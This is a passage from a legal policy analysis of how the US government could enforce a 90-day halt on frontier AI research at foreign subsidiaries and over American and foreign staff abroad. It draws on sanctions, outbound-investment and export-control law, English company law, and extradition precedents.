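Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 with the COINS Act, which added a title to the Defense Production Act. One part of the Defense Production Act therefore now applies to conduct abroad, though it concerns investment rather than research. According to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025), the statute keeps the existing structure, which covers US persons and their controlled foreign entities. In October 2026 the Treasury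 proposed regulations that would add more technologies and target countries (*Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026). The existing rule stays in force in the meantime, and Congress has given the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to finish, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The Treasury received only about 100 notifications of investments in the programme's first 21 months, so companies have little experience to draw on when judging which steps are reasonable.

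The "best efforts" duty in the EU's Russia sanctions is similar. Under the recitals to the 2024 regulation that added it, a parent has to take only the steps that are feasible given its size and how much control it really has. The recitals also allow for cases where a parent cannot exercise control for reasons it did not cause, such as the law of the subsidiary's country. For example, a German parent whose Kazakh subsidiary sells banned machine parts to Russia must try to stop the sales, and it breaches the duty if it knows about them and does nothing, unless Kazakh law prevents it from intervening.

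A duty to try may be enough for sanctions, because an embargo is less effective when some trade gets through but still hurts its target. A research halt can fail if even one laboratory has a copy of the weights, because that laboratory can continue the work that worried the government. If the London managers refuse to stop and the parent has tried everything, the research continues and nobody has broken American law. Congress could narrow this gap by setting minimum steps for the parent, such as cutting off London's access to the parent's computers within an hour, passing a shareholder's resolution the same day, and reporting any refusal to the government immediately. The government would then at least know about the refusal early enough to ask Britain for help.

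### Forbidding nationals to approve or help

The Iran regulations separately ban facilitation. No US person, wherever located, may approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that a US person could not legally carry out. The ban covers the parent company and any US person who sits on the subsidiary's board or manages part of its business. The regulations also treat it as facilitation if the parent changes its approval procedures so that the subsidiary can make a forbidden deal without asking.

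The outbound investment rule has a narrower ban on "knowingly directing" a foreign company's transaction. An American director of a foreign company can comply by recusing themselves from the negotiations, the documents and the vote. The ban formerly applied only to investments that the rule prohibits, but the COINS Act extends it to those that a US person would only have to report to the Treasury, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains. In *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects that American directors and officers of foreign companies will have to recuse themselves from both kinds of investment, although much depends on the final regulations.

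Recusal keeps the American director out of trouble, but it does not stop the transaction. Five British directors can still approve a training run without their American colleague. The Iran sanctions had this gap until 2012, when a foreign subsidiary could generally trade with Iran as long as no American took part and the goods did not come from the United States. Congress evidently thought the ban on facilitation was not enough, since it added the rule that binds subsidiaries directly.

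The ban would work better against an AI laboratory than against a trading company if the laboratory depends on its parent every day. A London laboratory may need money from Delaware, computing capacity in Virginia, and new code and advice from California. An American who provided any of these during the halt would be facilitating the research. But a London team that already has the weights, its own servers and several months' cash could continue without this support.

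Combining this ban with a duty on the parent also takes careful drafting. The duty requires the parent to intervene in the subsidiary's affairs, but a cautious lawyer will read a ban on facilitation as a reason to stay out of them. Parents that trade in sanctioned countries sometimes exclude their American staff from a subsidiary's decisions for this reason. A halt order should therefore state that instructions to stop work, secure the weights or report to the government do not count as facilitation.

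### How the control tests differ

All three methods need a test for deciding which foreign companies belong to an American group. The FRONTIER Act's July text did not define "control". Congress could borrow a definition from existing law, but the tests there vary considerably. The table shows how each test would apply if Congress copied it into the halt order.

| Source of the test | Ownership | Board | Other forms of control | UK subsidiary (100%) | Singapore venture (40%) |
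|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba sanctions | "Owned", with no figure | No separate test | "Controlled", with no definition | Covered | Probably not covered, but the wording is open |
| Iran sanctions | 50% or more, by vote or by value | Majority of seats | Control of actions, policies or personnel decisions | Covered | Covered only if the parent has a board majority or control in practice |
| Outbound investment rule | More than 50% of votes | More than 50% of the board's voting power | Position as general partner, managing member or investment fund adviser | Covered | Covered only if the parent has most of the board's votes |
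| EU "best efforts" duty | 50% or more, or a majority interest | Power to appoint or remove a majority | Dominant influence in practice | Covered | Covered only if the parent dominates the venture in practice |
| US review of foreign investment | Majority or "dominant minority" of votes | Board representation, as one means of control | Any means of deciding important matters | Covered | Possibly covered, depending on the contracts |

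Every test covers the UK subsidiary. The Singapore venture falls outside most of them as long as the local partner holds the other 60 per cent and actually makes the decisions, but small changes to the deal would change that.

If the parent keeps 40 per cent of the votes but also buys enough non-voting shares to hold 55 per cent of the venture's value, the Iran test now covers the venture, because it counts either votes or value. The outbound test does not cover it, because the definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Parent*, refers only to votes, board power and a few management positions. Only the Iran test covers an equal joint venture, since exactly 50 per cent is enough under that test but not under the outbound one. If the parent holds 40 per cent but appoints four of seven directors with equal votes, both tests cover the venture.

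AI ventures raise a further problem because the minority partner may supply the technology. The licence for the weights might let the American company decide who can use the model, which safety tests the venture must run, and whether it may train a successor. These terms make no difference under the outbound test. Under the Iran test, the government could argue that they give the American company control of the venture's "actions" or "policies". The argument is good if the licence effectively gives the American company the final say on all research. It is weaker if the company can only veto dangerous uses of its own model, because a supplier can have a veto over one product without running the customer's business.

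The broadest test in the table comes from the US rules for reviewing foreign purchases of American companies, under which a "dominant minority" of shares can be enough for control. A 40 per cent stake might be dominant if thousands of people hold the other shares, but hardly if a single partner holds them all. But in an example in the eCFR, a shareholder that appoints one of seven directors and has only the usual minority protections does not control the company.

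With a fixed ownership percentage, a company knows at once whether it has to stop, which is valuable in an emergency, but owners may sell just enough shares to fall below the threshold. A test of actual control is harder to evade but slower to apply, because officials must read contracts and find out who gives the orders. For a halt, Congress could sensibly use both, automatically covering every company at or above 50 per cent ownership and letting the Commerce Department name others after looking at how they are run.

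### Rules that depend on headquarters

Commerce's latest chip controls use a company's nationality for a different purpose, which is to determine which data-centre customers trigger a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. One part requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company incorporated in Ireland is therefore treated like one headquartered in Beijing if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

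Another part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because Commerce fears that buyers there will pass them on. It excludes qualifying users that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, although the supplier must report these transactions. If the UK subsidiary opened a data centre in Malaysia, it could probably use this exclusion, assuming the group's head office is in the United States. The Singapore venture probably could not, because its ultimate parent is more likely to be the local partner that owns 60 per cent. Without the exclusion, it would need a licence to receive more of the same chips.

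Under this rule, American ownership gives the UK subsidiary an advantage and no new duty. Whether someone may send chips to a foreign company depends on that company's nationality, but whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must get the licence. A foreign company that passes chips on also needs a licence, but the reason is that it holds American technology. Commerce does not regulate how the company runs its research.

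The affiliates rule of September 2025 works in much the same way. Commerce keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology, and the rule would extend the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. CustomsMobile's *Guidelines for Applying 50 Percent Ownership Rule to Entity List Entries* explains that indirect stakes count and that Commerce adds together the stakes of different listed owners. The rule would therefore cover a company owned 40 per cent by one listed company and 10 per cent by another. Commerce suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

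A government could use rules like these to pressure a laboratory that ignored a halt. It could withdraw the exclusion for American-owned users or put the laboratory on a list, and suppliers would then need a licence to send it new chips. The laboratory could still run the model on the chips it already had, so this would be a slow way to enforce a 90-day order.

### Whether international law allows orders to subsidiaries

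Lawyers have argued for decades about orders that go further and command the foreign company. The American Law Institute took a middle position in section 414 of its *Restatement (Third)* of 1987. Ordinarily, a state could not regulate a company formed under foreign law just because the state's nationals owned or controlled it. The state could give the parent instructions about matters such as uniform accounting, disclosure to investors and consolidated tax returns. Anything more was for exceptional cases, and depended on all the circumstances, including:

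- whether the regulation was essential to a programme that served a major national interest
- whether the programme could work only if it also covered foreign subsidiaries
- whether the regulation conflicted, or was likely to conflict, with the law or policy of the subsidiary's own country

In these exceptional cases the state could address either the parent or the subsidiary, but it had a heavier burden of justification if it chose the subsidiary.

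A halt on dangerous research would satisfy the first two conditions better than most sanctions do, provided the government had good evidence of the danger. Stopping the California team achieves little if the London team can run the same experiments on the same model. Whether a halt would satisfy the third condition depends on Britain. There might be no conflict if the British government agreed that the model was dangerous, but the conflict would be direct if it was paying for the research or had told the laboratory to continue.

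Section 414 is no longer a safe authority, though, because it built on section 403's reasonableness test, which the *Restatement (Fourth)* no longer treats as customary law. Section 414 is probably more useful now as a guide to what other governments might tolerate.

Critics reject even the limited version. They rely on *Barcelona Traction* to argue that a London company is British whoever owns it, so neither territory nor nationality gives the United States jurisdiction. The European Community took this position in 1982, when it protested against President Reagan's attempt to stop American-owned companies in Europe from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch court agreed in the *Sensor* case. European governments have been less consistent since. Li points out that the EU did not protest when Congress extended the Iran sanctions to subsidiaries in 2012, but objected strongly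 when the United States restored the same sanctions in 2018. In 2012 Europe had been tightening its own sanctions on Iran, but by 2018 its companies had started to invest there again. However, politics does not explain every response, because neither the Netherlands nor France protested against the CWT fine even though both disagreed with the American embargo on Cuba.

Defenders of these orders say that the real target is the parent, which is American on any test. Li examines this argument by imagining a version of the Iran rule that does not address the subsidiary, but makes an American company liable to penalties if a foreign entity it owns or controls deals with Iran. This version leaves the subsidiary exactly as free to trade as the real rule does and penalizes the same parent, although it looks like ordinary regulation of a company on American soil. Li concludes that the two versions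 should both be valid or both be invalid, and that a court should consider the circumstances instead of the wording, as a comment on section 414 also recommends.

Li is right about strict liability. If the parent is liable whatever it does, the law is really regulating the subsidiary, even if it is worded as a duty on the parent. But his argument doesn't extend so easily to a duty to take reasonable steps. A parent under that duty answers for its own decisions, most of which it makes at home, and it has obeyed the law if it makes a proper effort and fails. Because the subsidiary remains free under American law to refuse, the duty is easier to defend internationally than the Iran rule but less certain to stop the research.

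Congress could also bind the subsidiary despite the legal risk, because American courts would apply a clear statute anyway. British courts, however, would not have to enforce the statute, and a subsidiary in Britain would still have to follow British law.

### What the parent can do

If the subsidiary's directors cooperate, the parent can stop most of the work in an afternoon. If they don't, the parent's powers depend on English company law. Many private companies in England use the standard "model articles" as their internal rules, which allow shareholders with at least 75 per cent of the votes to direct the board to take or refrain from an action. The hypothetical parent has all the votes, so it can sign a written resolution the same day telling the London board to suspend research with the model.

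Replacing the directors can take longer. A majority shareholder can always remove a director, but the procedure in the Companies Act 2006 requires 28 days' notice and a meeting. The notice period would use up nearly a third of a 90-day halt. Wholly owned subsidiaries often have articles that let the parent dismiss a director immediately by letter, and a parent without such a clause can use its votes to add one. A government that expected to need a halt could require developers to adopt these clauses beforehand, at little expense.

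The directors owe duties to the subsidiary, not directly to the parent. They must follow the articles, use independent judgement, and promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering the interests of employees and others. In a solvent company with a single shareholder, these duties will rarely justify ignoring a valid resolution to pause. They may matter more if the pause would break an important contract or if British law requires the work to continue. The parent cannot authorise the directors to break British law. In the French *Fruehauf* case, a court sided with local directors who wanted to perform a contract despite the American parent's instructions.

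Cutting off the subsidiary's money is slower and may backfire. A research company with 200 staff and large computing bills could run out of cash within weeks if it had no reserves. But once insolvency is close, English law requires the directors to consider the creditors' interests, which may give them good reason to sell assets or finish paid work. If the company goes into administration (a British insolvency procedure), an outside insolvency practitioner takes over from the directors the parent chose, and the parent loses much of its control.

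Keeping the staff on full pay while they do other work or stay at home would be safer. Wages for 90 days are a small cost to a leading developer. Closing the laboratory would be more expensive and slower, because an employer that plans to dismiss 100 or more people at one site within 90 days must consult their representatives, and the first dismissals cannot take effect for at least 45 days.

The parent's fastest options require no action by the subsidiary's board. The parent can cancel the London staff's accounts on its own systems, stop sending new versions of the model, and withdraw the computing capacity it provides. These steps would not shut down the copy in Norway, which runs on servers the subsidiary rents itself. To do that, the parent would need the administrator's passwords or the cooperation of someone who had them. If the weights licence allowed the parent to suspend the subsidiary's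 right to use the model, the parent could also ask an English court for an urgent injunction. The court would be enforcing a private contract, so Britain would not have to accept that American public law applied in London.

The parent has much less power over the Singapore venture. With 40 per cent of the votes, it can block changes to the venture's constitution, which need 75 per cent, but it cannot pass a resolution to stop research or remove directors whom the partner supports. It can recall its own employees, withhold new versions of the model and refuse to put in more money, but the partner may then sue for breach unless the contracts allow for a government order.

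Votes don't always determine what a company does in practice. Managers at Arm's Chinese joint venture and at the Chinese arm of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia defied instructions from abroad. Even the directors whom the American parent appoints to the Singapore board may not be able to help it much, because they owe their duties to the venture. If they vote to stop the venture's research only because the US government has told the parent to stop, the partner can accuse them of putting the parent's interests first.

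## Citizens and permanent residents working abroad

If a foreign subsidiary's directors refuse to stop its work, or the parent has too few votes to make them, the home government can turn to the subsidiary's staff. The hypothetical developer's UK subsidiary employs 30 US citizens and 10 US permanent residents. The US claim to jurisdiction over the citizens is about as strong as the nationality principle allows, and it doesn't depend on who owns their employer. But the government would be trying to control engineers' know-how, which they can use for any employer in any country.

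Governments have mostly regulated their nationals' work abroad by banning unlicensed assistance with specific dangerous activities, such as building missiles. The ban applies anywhere in the world, even if the national brings only experience from home.

### The American rule on "support"

The main American example is section 744.6 of the export regulations. The Commerce Department introduced it in 1991 to stop Americans helping foreign programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The section binds US persons, so it applies equally to the 30 citizens and the 10 permanent residents in London, but not to their British employer.

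The eCFR's current *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids unlicensed "support" for five kinds of work. Support includes moving foreign goods between or within foreign countries, or arranging for others to move them. It also includes performing any "contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the listed work. This last clause covers skills, so an American who designs a part, repairs a machine or negotiates a purchase for a foreign missile programme needs a licence, even if every component is foreign.

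The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An engineer also needs to know only that the work *may* help a weapons programme. Someone who suspects that a customer is buying for such a programme and decides not to ask is therefore at risk. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

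Most of the prohibitions do not apply to work for an ally:

| Subject of the work | Where the ban applies | Work in London for a British customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | In or by any country outside a list of exempt countries | Not covered, as the UK is on the list |
| Missiles | In or by certain countries, including China and Iran | Not covered |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Anywhere | Covered |
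| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | In or by countries outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such technology | Not covered, as the UK is a member |
| Military intelligence | In Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries | Not covered |

The regulation is also narrower than the statute that authorizes it. In 2022 Congress added power over foreign military, security and intelligence services to the statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in July 2024 to use much of that power, but as of August 2026 the regulation still covered only military intelligence.

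However, Commerce can notify people by name that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" support for one of the five subjects. An official can give this notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days, so Commerce could notify all 40 Americans in London in a day if it could connect their research to one of the subjects.

### Chip engineers in China

In October 2022 Commerce applied this notice power to a whole industry. It announced that US persons needed a licence to supply or service equipment for Chinese factories making advanced chips, even if none of the equipment was American. Chips are not one of the five subjects, but Commerce connected them by stating that the work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. It could try the same argument with AI and biological weapons. The statute requires a link to *specific* weapons, which would again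 be an obstacle, but no court appears to have tested the argument for chips.

Companies reacted within days. Gordon (2022) reported in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* that the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American staff to stop research immediately, and that the Dutch company ASML told its US staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers. Asia Times cited a Taiwanese report that engineers from the chip-equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had started leaving Chinese factories over a single weekend. According to Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice*, the memory-chip maker YMTC asked Americans in core posts to resign, and several people had already left. YMTC's chief executive, a US passport holder, had moved to another post in September, before the rule came out.

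Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who stopped work. Gordon cites an estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Jeong's *What about US export controls* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* survey that found 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. Both figures cover people who might have had to choose, so they are weak evidence of how many left.

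Some of those who left probably had no legal need to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explained that the chip notice applied to people who authorise deliveries, make them or service the equipment. It did not apply to clerical work, or to chip development that was not directly related to supplying or servicing particular items. Many American engineers employed by a Chinese factory could therefore have stayed. Commerce wanted to deprive China of expertise without interrupting work at American or allied companies, so in 2023 it also excluded individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, as long as no Chinese company holds a majority. The staff in London would fall within that exclusion.

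The longer-term effect is weaker. Two US citizens at AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chip tools, eventually gave up key technical posts, which reduced its core technical team from nine to seven (Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*). Both stayed with the company, and AMEC assured investors that its research would not suffer. Its founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, kept his job and gave up his US citizenship. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Yin planned to sell a small part of his shares to pay the resulting taxes.

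A short halt on AI research would depend mainly on how employers first react. Employers such as Naura reacted strongly, stopping their own staff before any prosecutor was involved because they feared losing American technology. The London subsidiary depends on its American parent at least as much as Naura depended on American suppliers.

### The 2025 guidance on training AI

The Commerce Department applied section 744.6 to AI in May 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the statement, an American working anywhere in the world may need a licence for any service or employment that they know may assist the training of AI models for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, an American who maintains a training run in a Malaysian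 data centre for a client headquartered in Beijing could need a licence.

Under the statement's second condition, a licence is required only if there is also knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A chatbot for online shopping would not meet that condition, but an American who had reason to think that a military intelligence service would also receive the model could not safely ignore that possibility. Commerce also warned that it might add foreign companies that train such models to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, even if they had broken no rule.

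A policy statement cannot create a new offence, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that this one gives companies "knowledge" that can trigger licence requirements. A defence lawyer could reply that an engineer cannot learn what a particular model is for from a general warning about Chinese AI. That seems right, but the warning makes it harder for an engineer to claim that they never considered the question.

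None of these restrictions applies to civilian research in London for an American parent. If the Singapore venture knowingly trained a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency, its American employees would clearly need licences.

### The nuclear and chemical precedents

Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, which controls American help for foreign nuclear energy, is a closer model for a halt. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States without authorisation. Part 810 sets out when the department gives this authorisation, and it covers technical assistance, including instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting.

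Unlike section 744.6, part 810 applies to civilian projects and does not require the government to prove that the engineer knew of any link to a weapon. The department authorises in advance most ordinary civilian reactor work in listed friendly countries, including the UK, and requires individual permission for more sensitive work or other destinations. It exempts public information and the results of fundamental research. Allen Ho, a naturalised American engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company without the required permission. He pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence in 2017.

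Congress could write a similar rule for AI. It would forbid US persons to help develop models above a certain level of capability abroad, grant a general authorisation for work in friendly countries, and let Commerce suspend that authorisation when it orders a halt. The Americans in London would need permission from the day of the suspension. The rule would be harder to draft than the one for nuclear energy, because experts can disagree about how capable a model is, whereas an enrichment plant is easy to recognise.

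The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further by requiring states to use nationality-based jurisdiction. Under article VII, each member state must criminalize the activities that the treaty prohibits, both on its own territory and when its nationals carry them out abroad. An American chemist who makes nerve agent in London commits a crime under both American and British law. The duty to cover conduct abroad applies only to natural persons, so a company's foreign subsidiary is left mainly to the country where it operates.

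Almost every state has joined the convention, which avoids the main weakness of a purely national ban. When two countries prohibit the same act, neither can easily object that the other is imposing its policy, and extradition becomes much simpler. An AI treaty with a clause like article VII would make a halt order more effective in London than harsher American penalties would.

Some governments base similar controls on residence. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers technical assistance that residents of a member state give in other countries, when it relates to listed items and certain weapons or military uses. A French engineer living in London is therefore outside that part of the regulation, whereas an American living there is still a US person.

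### Two prosecutions

In September 2021 three former members of US intelligence agencies or the military settled criminal charges over their work in the United Arab Emirates. According to Lawfare, they began as contractors for an American company that provided cyber services to the Emirati government and continued after an Emirati company took over the project. They gave Emirati intelligence "zero-click" tools, which break into a phone without any action by its owner. American arms-export rules require a licence for defence services to foreigners, even if an American provides them abroad, and the men had none for this work.

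HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M* gives the total penalty as $1,685,000. Each man agreed to pay between $335,000 and $750,000 and accepted a lifetime ban on security clearances, according to George Mason University. Morrison Foerster's *Prosecuting Project Raven* notes that in return, the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. Lawfare calls the outcome extraordinarily lenient. Daniel Gericke, one of the three, was no longer a US citizen by the time of the settlement but still had to pay.

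Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency expert who lived in Singapore, spoke about blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at a conference in Pyongyang in April 2019, although the State Department had refused him permission to visit North Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Citizen Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Assist North Korea*, he and others explained how North Korea could use the technology to launder money and evade sanctions, and answered questions from the audience. He later made plans to move cryptocurrency between North and South Korea. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA, and a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine (U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*).

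Griffith's talk used publicly available information, according to Blockworks' *Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison*. The offence was providing a service to North Korea, so it made no difference that the audience could have read much of the material elsewhere. Because Griffith pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much of the talk was protected speech.

Singapore's police helped with the investigation, but US agents arrested Griffith at Los Angeles airport. A Spanish judge released one of his alleged partners, the Spaniard Alejandro Cao de Benós, at the request of prosecutors, who doubted that his alleged conduct was a crime in Spain, CriptoNoticias reported. The judge did take away Cao de Benós's passport.

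These cases are imperfect guides to a halt on AI research, because in both the Americans helped a foreign government when the rules clearly required a licence. A jury would probably have more sympathy for a researcher who continued lawful civilian work in London for an American-owned employer. Personal notice of the order would make the prosecution's case much easier, because the researcher could no longer claim to have misunderstood it.

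### Reaching a person in another country

The United States can't send marshals into the London laboratory, but it can put pressure on citizens through property, travel and the threat of arrest. The basic authority is *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer was an American oil executive living in France, where a US consul served him with subpoenas (court orders to testify or produce evidence) for a criminal trial about a bribery scandal. When he refused to come, the trial court held him in contempt, fined him a total of $60,000 and allowed the government to take the money from his US property.

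The Supreme Court upheld the fines. It reasoned that Blackmer still owed duties to the United States as a citizen, and that the consul had only given notice and had not used force on French soil. The current statute allows such subpoenas for US nationals and residents who are abroad, with fines of up to $100,000. It may not cover a permanent resident whose real home is now in London.

A subpoena could make an American researcher give evidence about what the laboratory is doing, but could not order the researcher to stop. Congress would need to provide for an injunction (a court order to do or not do something) to do that, and *Blackmer* suggests that a court could enforce it against the researcher's property in the United States. AI staff often have substantial property there. Besides savings or a house, many hold shares or options in the American parent, which may be worth far more than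 a year's salary in London.

The government can also revoke a passport. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, campaigned to expose the agency's officers and sources. The State Department revoked his passport in 1979, and the Supreme Court upheld the revocation in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) because his activities were likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. Agee stayed abroad and later travelled on passports from Grenada and Nicaragua. An American in London whose passport is revoked remains a citizen and may keep the right to live and work in Britain for some time. Revocation would therefore penalize a researcher who travels a lot, but would not by itself stop the research.

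Extradition is the only one of these methods that can bring an unwilling person back, but it is poorly suited to a 90-day halt. The US-UK treaty covers offences that carry at least a year in prison in both countries. If the conduct took place outside the United States, a British court normally also asks whether British law would punish equivalent conduct abroad. Continuing to train a model after an American order to stop is not a crime in Britain. Even if Parliament made it a crime to defy a British halt, the court would still ask whether that crime applied to British researchers in, say, California.

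Courts apply the test to each charge. Willkie (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes a Spanish decision that allowed extradition to the United States on two of five corruption charges. The court refused the other three largely because the American evidence did not establish conspiracy under Spanish law. The same problem could arise in enforcing a halt, because prosecutors would probably charge several researchers jointly with conspiring to defy it. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own nationals, although the UK does not.

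The case could easily take longer than the halt. It is mainly useful as a threat, since a researcher with an outstanding American charge could not safely visit family or attend a conference in the United States. That will deter someone who hopes to return to California, but perhaps not someone who has settled permanently in London.

### China's approach to travel

China can avoid much of this problem by controlling who leaves the country. Its agencies have begun to require AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The restriction applies to people in advanced AI work whom the government considers strategically important. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that these include founders,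 researchers and executives, but that it is unclear whether officials select them by seniority or by role. China had already held the passports of academics and managers at state companies for years, and in 2026 it stopped the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving.

Chinese police can reach a researcher in Hangzhou, so China can enforce an order to stop work there without another government's help. The travel rule keeps researchers in China but can't bring back those who have already left, although the government may be able to put pressure on their relatives or property in China. The rule may also lead talented people to leave early or never come back. Nusca quotes Damien Ma of Carnegie China, a research centre, who thinks incentives keep talent better than restrictions do.

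The United States would struggle to do the same. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) the Supreme Court treated the right to travel as part of the liberty that the Constitution protects. *Agee* lets the government restrict one dangerous person's travel, but requiring thousands of engineers to get permission for personal trips abroad would go much further.

### What a government can order, and how people can escape it

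An order to stop work is much easier to enforce than an order to do work. A person can obey the first by staying away from work, and the employer's access records will show whether they did. Obeying the second takes skill and goodwill, and an unwilling engineer can work slowly or make mistakes that nobody can prove were deliberate. The Constitution also bans involuntary servitude. Courts have allowed exceptions for public duties such as military service and testimony, but these are very unlikely to cover compulsory AI research in London.

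Ordering staff to do even a small task, rather than just to stop work, can create legal problems. For example, an American engineer ordered to lock the copy of the weights in Norway might commit an offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act if the subsidiary's managers had forbidden it, because the engineer would be interfering with the system without authority. Stopping work is legally safer, but it could still breach the employment contract, since English courts would not normally accept an American ban as an excuse for refusing work that is lawful in England. The parent could solve most of this by promising to pay anyone who stops, and the order should require it to do so.

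Speech protections restrict what the order can cover. In *Agee* the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects citizens abroad, and a careful government would draft the order as if it does. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but stressed that people could still speak independently about the groups. By analogy, Congress could probably forbid Americans to work on a named model for a named laboratory. A ban on publishing results or criticising the halt would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Commerce's chip notice already excludes published information and fundamental research.

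Dual nationality does not exempt a US citizen abroad from US jurisdiction. In 1952 the Supreme Court upheld the treason conviction of Tomoya Kawakita, a dual US-Japanese citizen who had abused American prisoners of war at a Japanese factory. He had argued that he owed loyalty only to Japan while he lived there. Section 744.6 likewise binds every US citizen, whatever other nationality they hold. In practice, though, Britain has more reason to protect an engineer who is also British, and that engineer can stay in Britain without an American passport or a visa.

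Dual nationals can also give up their US citizenship, as Yin did. A citizen renounces by taking an oath before a US consular official abroad, and the State Department must then approve the loss of nationality. Renunciation does not cancel liability for earlier acts, and wealthy people may owe an exit tax. For a British-American researcher, renouncing is a realistic way to escape a long ban. A researcher with only US citizenship would become stateless and could find it hard to stay in Britain, so few would do it to get around a 90-day order. The 10 permanent residents can give up their status more easily, by filing a form.

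Congress could try to prevent this by binding everyone who was a US person on the day of the order. The argument for doing so is reasonable when someone renounces citizenship to escape an order they already know about, but it weakens with time because a former citizen no longer owes the duty that justified the claim in *Blackmer*.

### The 40 Americans and their 160 colleagues

Under existing law, section 744.6 would probably not stop the 40 Americans in London from doing general research. Sanctions under IEEPA might, because their employer is a foreign company. If Congress adopted a rule like part 810, all 40 would need a licence, and most would probably stop work. They would have been notified personally, their parent company would be telling them to comply, and they would have full pay while at home and careers to protect. Two or three might refuse, particularly those with British passports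 and no plans to return to America.

The other 160 staff could still carry on, but their progress would depend more on who the 40 Americans are than on how many there are. A senior YMTC engineer credited some of the company's American staff with breakthroughs in its memory chips. If the 40 include the head of the laboratory, the only two administrators of the Norwegian servers and the engineers who wrote the training code, the first week might be chaotic. If they are scattered across ordinary research teams, their colleagues could reassign the urgent work in a day or two.

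AI makes the missing staff easier to replace. The remaining researchers have a copy of the model, and if they already use it to write most of their code and run many of their experiments, they can give it more of the absent Americans' tasks. The London laboratory would lose 40 people but keep the model, which has no nationality and can run in as many copies as the Norwegian servers allow.

An order to the Americans would therefore slow the laboratory without reliably stopping it. The order would be more effective if it also required them to report whether the research was continuing, although British confidentiality law might limit what they could disclose. The government should use such orders sparingly, because after one or two, a laboratory that wanted to avoid them could give its passwords and most important jobs to non-Americans.

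## Non-citizen researchers and the export-control route to them

If a laboratory gives its most important jobs to non-Americans, the US government's power over them depends on where they are. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco has to obey American law, like anyone else there. If the same researcher moves to London, the United States loses its territorial jurisdiction over them, and the nationality principle gives authority to Canada instead. The hypothetical developer's 160 London staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents are all in this position.

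The United States can use export controls where it has no nationality link to a researcher. Its item-based controls bind whoever holds an American technology and can forbid the holder to release it to a foreign person without a licence. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, and any company not organized under US law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied such a restriction to two models made by the American developer Anthropic, which switched both off for all customers the same night.

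### How many researchers are foreign persons

The disruption from such a rule depends on how many of a developer's staff are foreign persons, which the usual statistics don't measure. Nearly half of the people who earn AI-related PhDs at American universities are not US citizens, according to The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). But many new graduates never join a leading developer, and non-citizens include permanent residents, who are not foreign persons.

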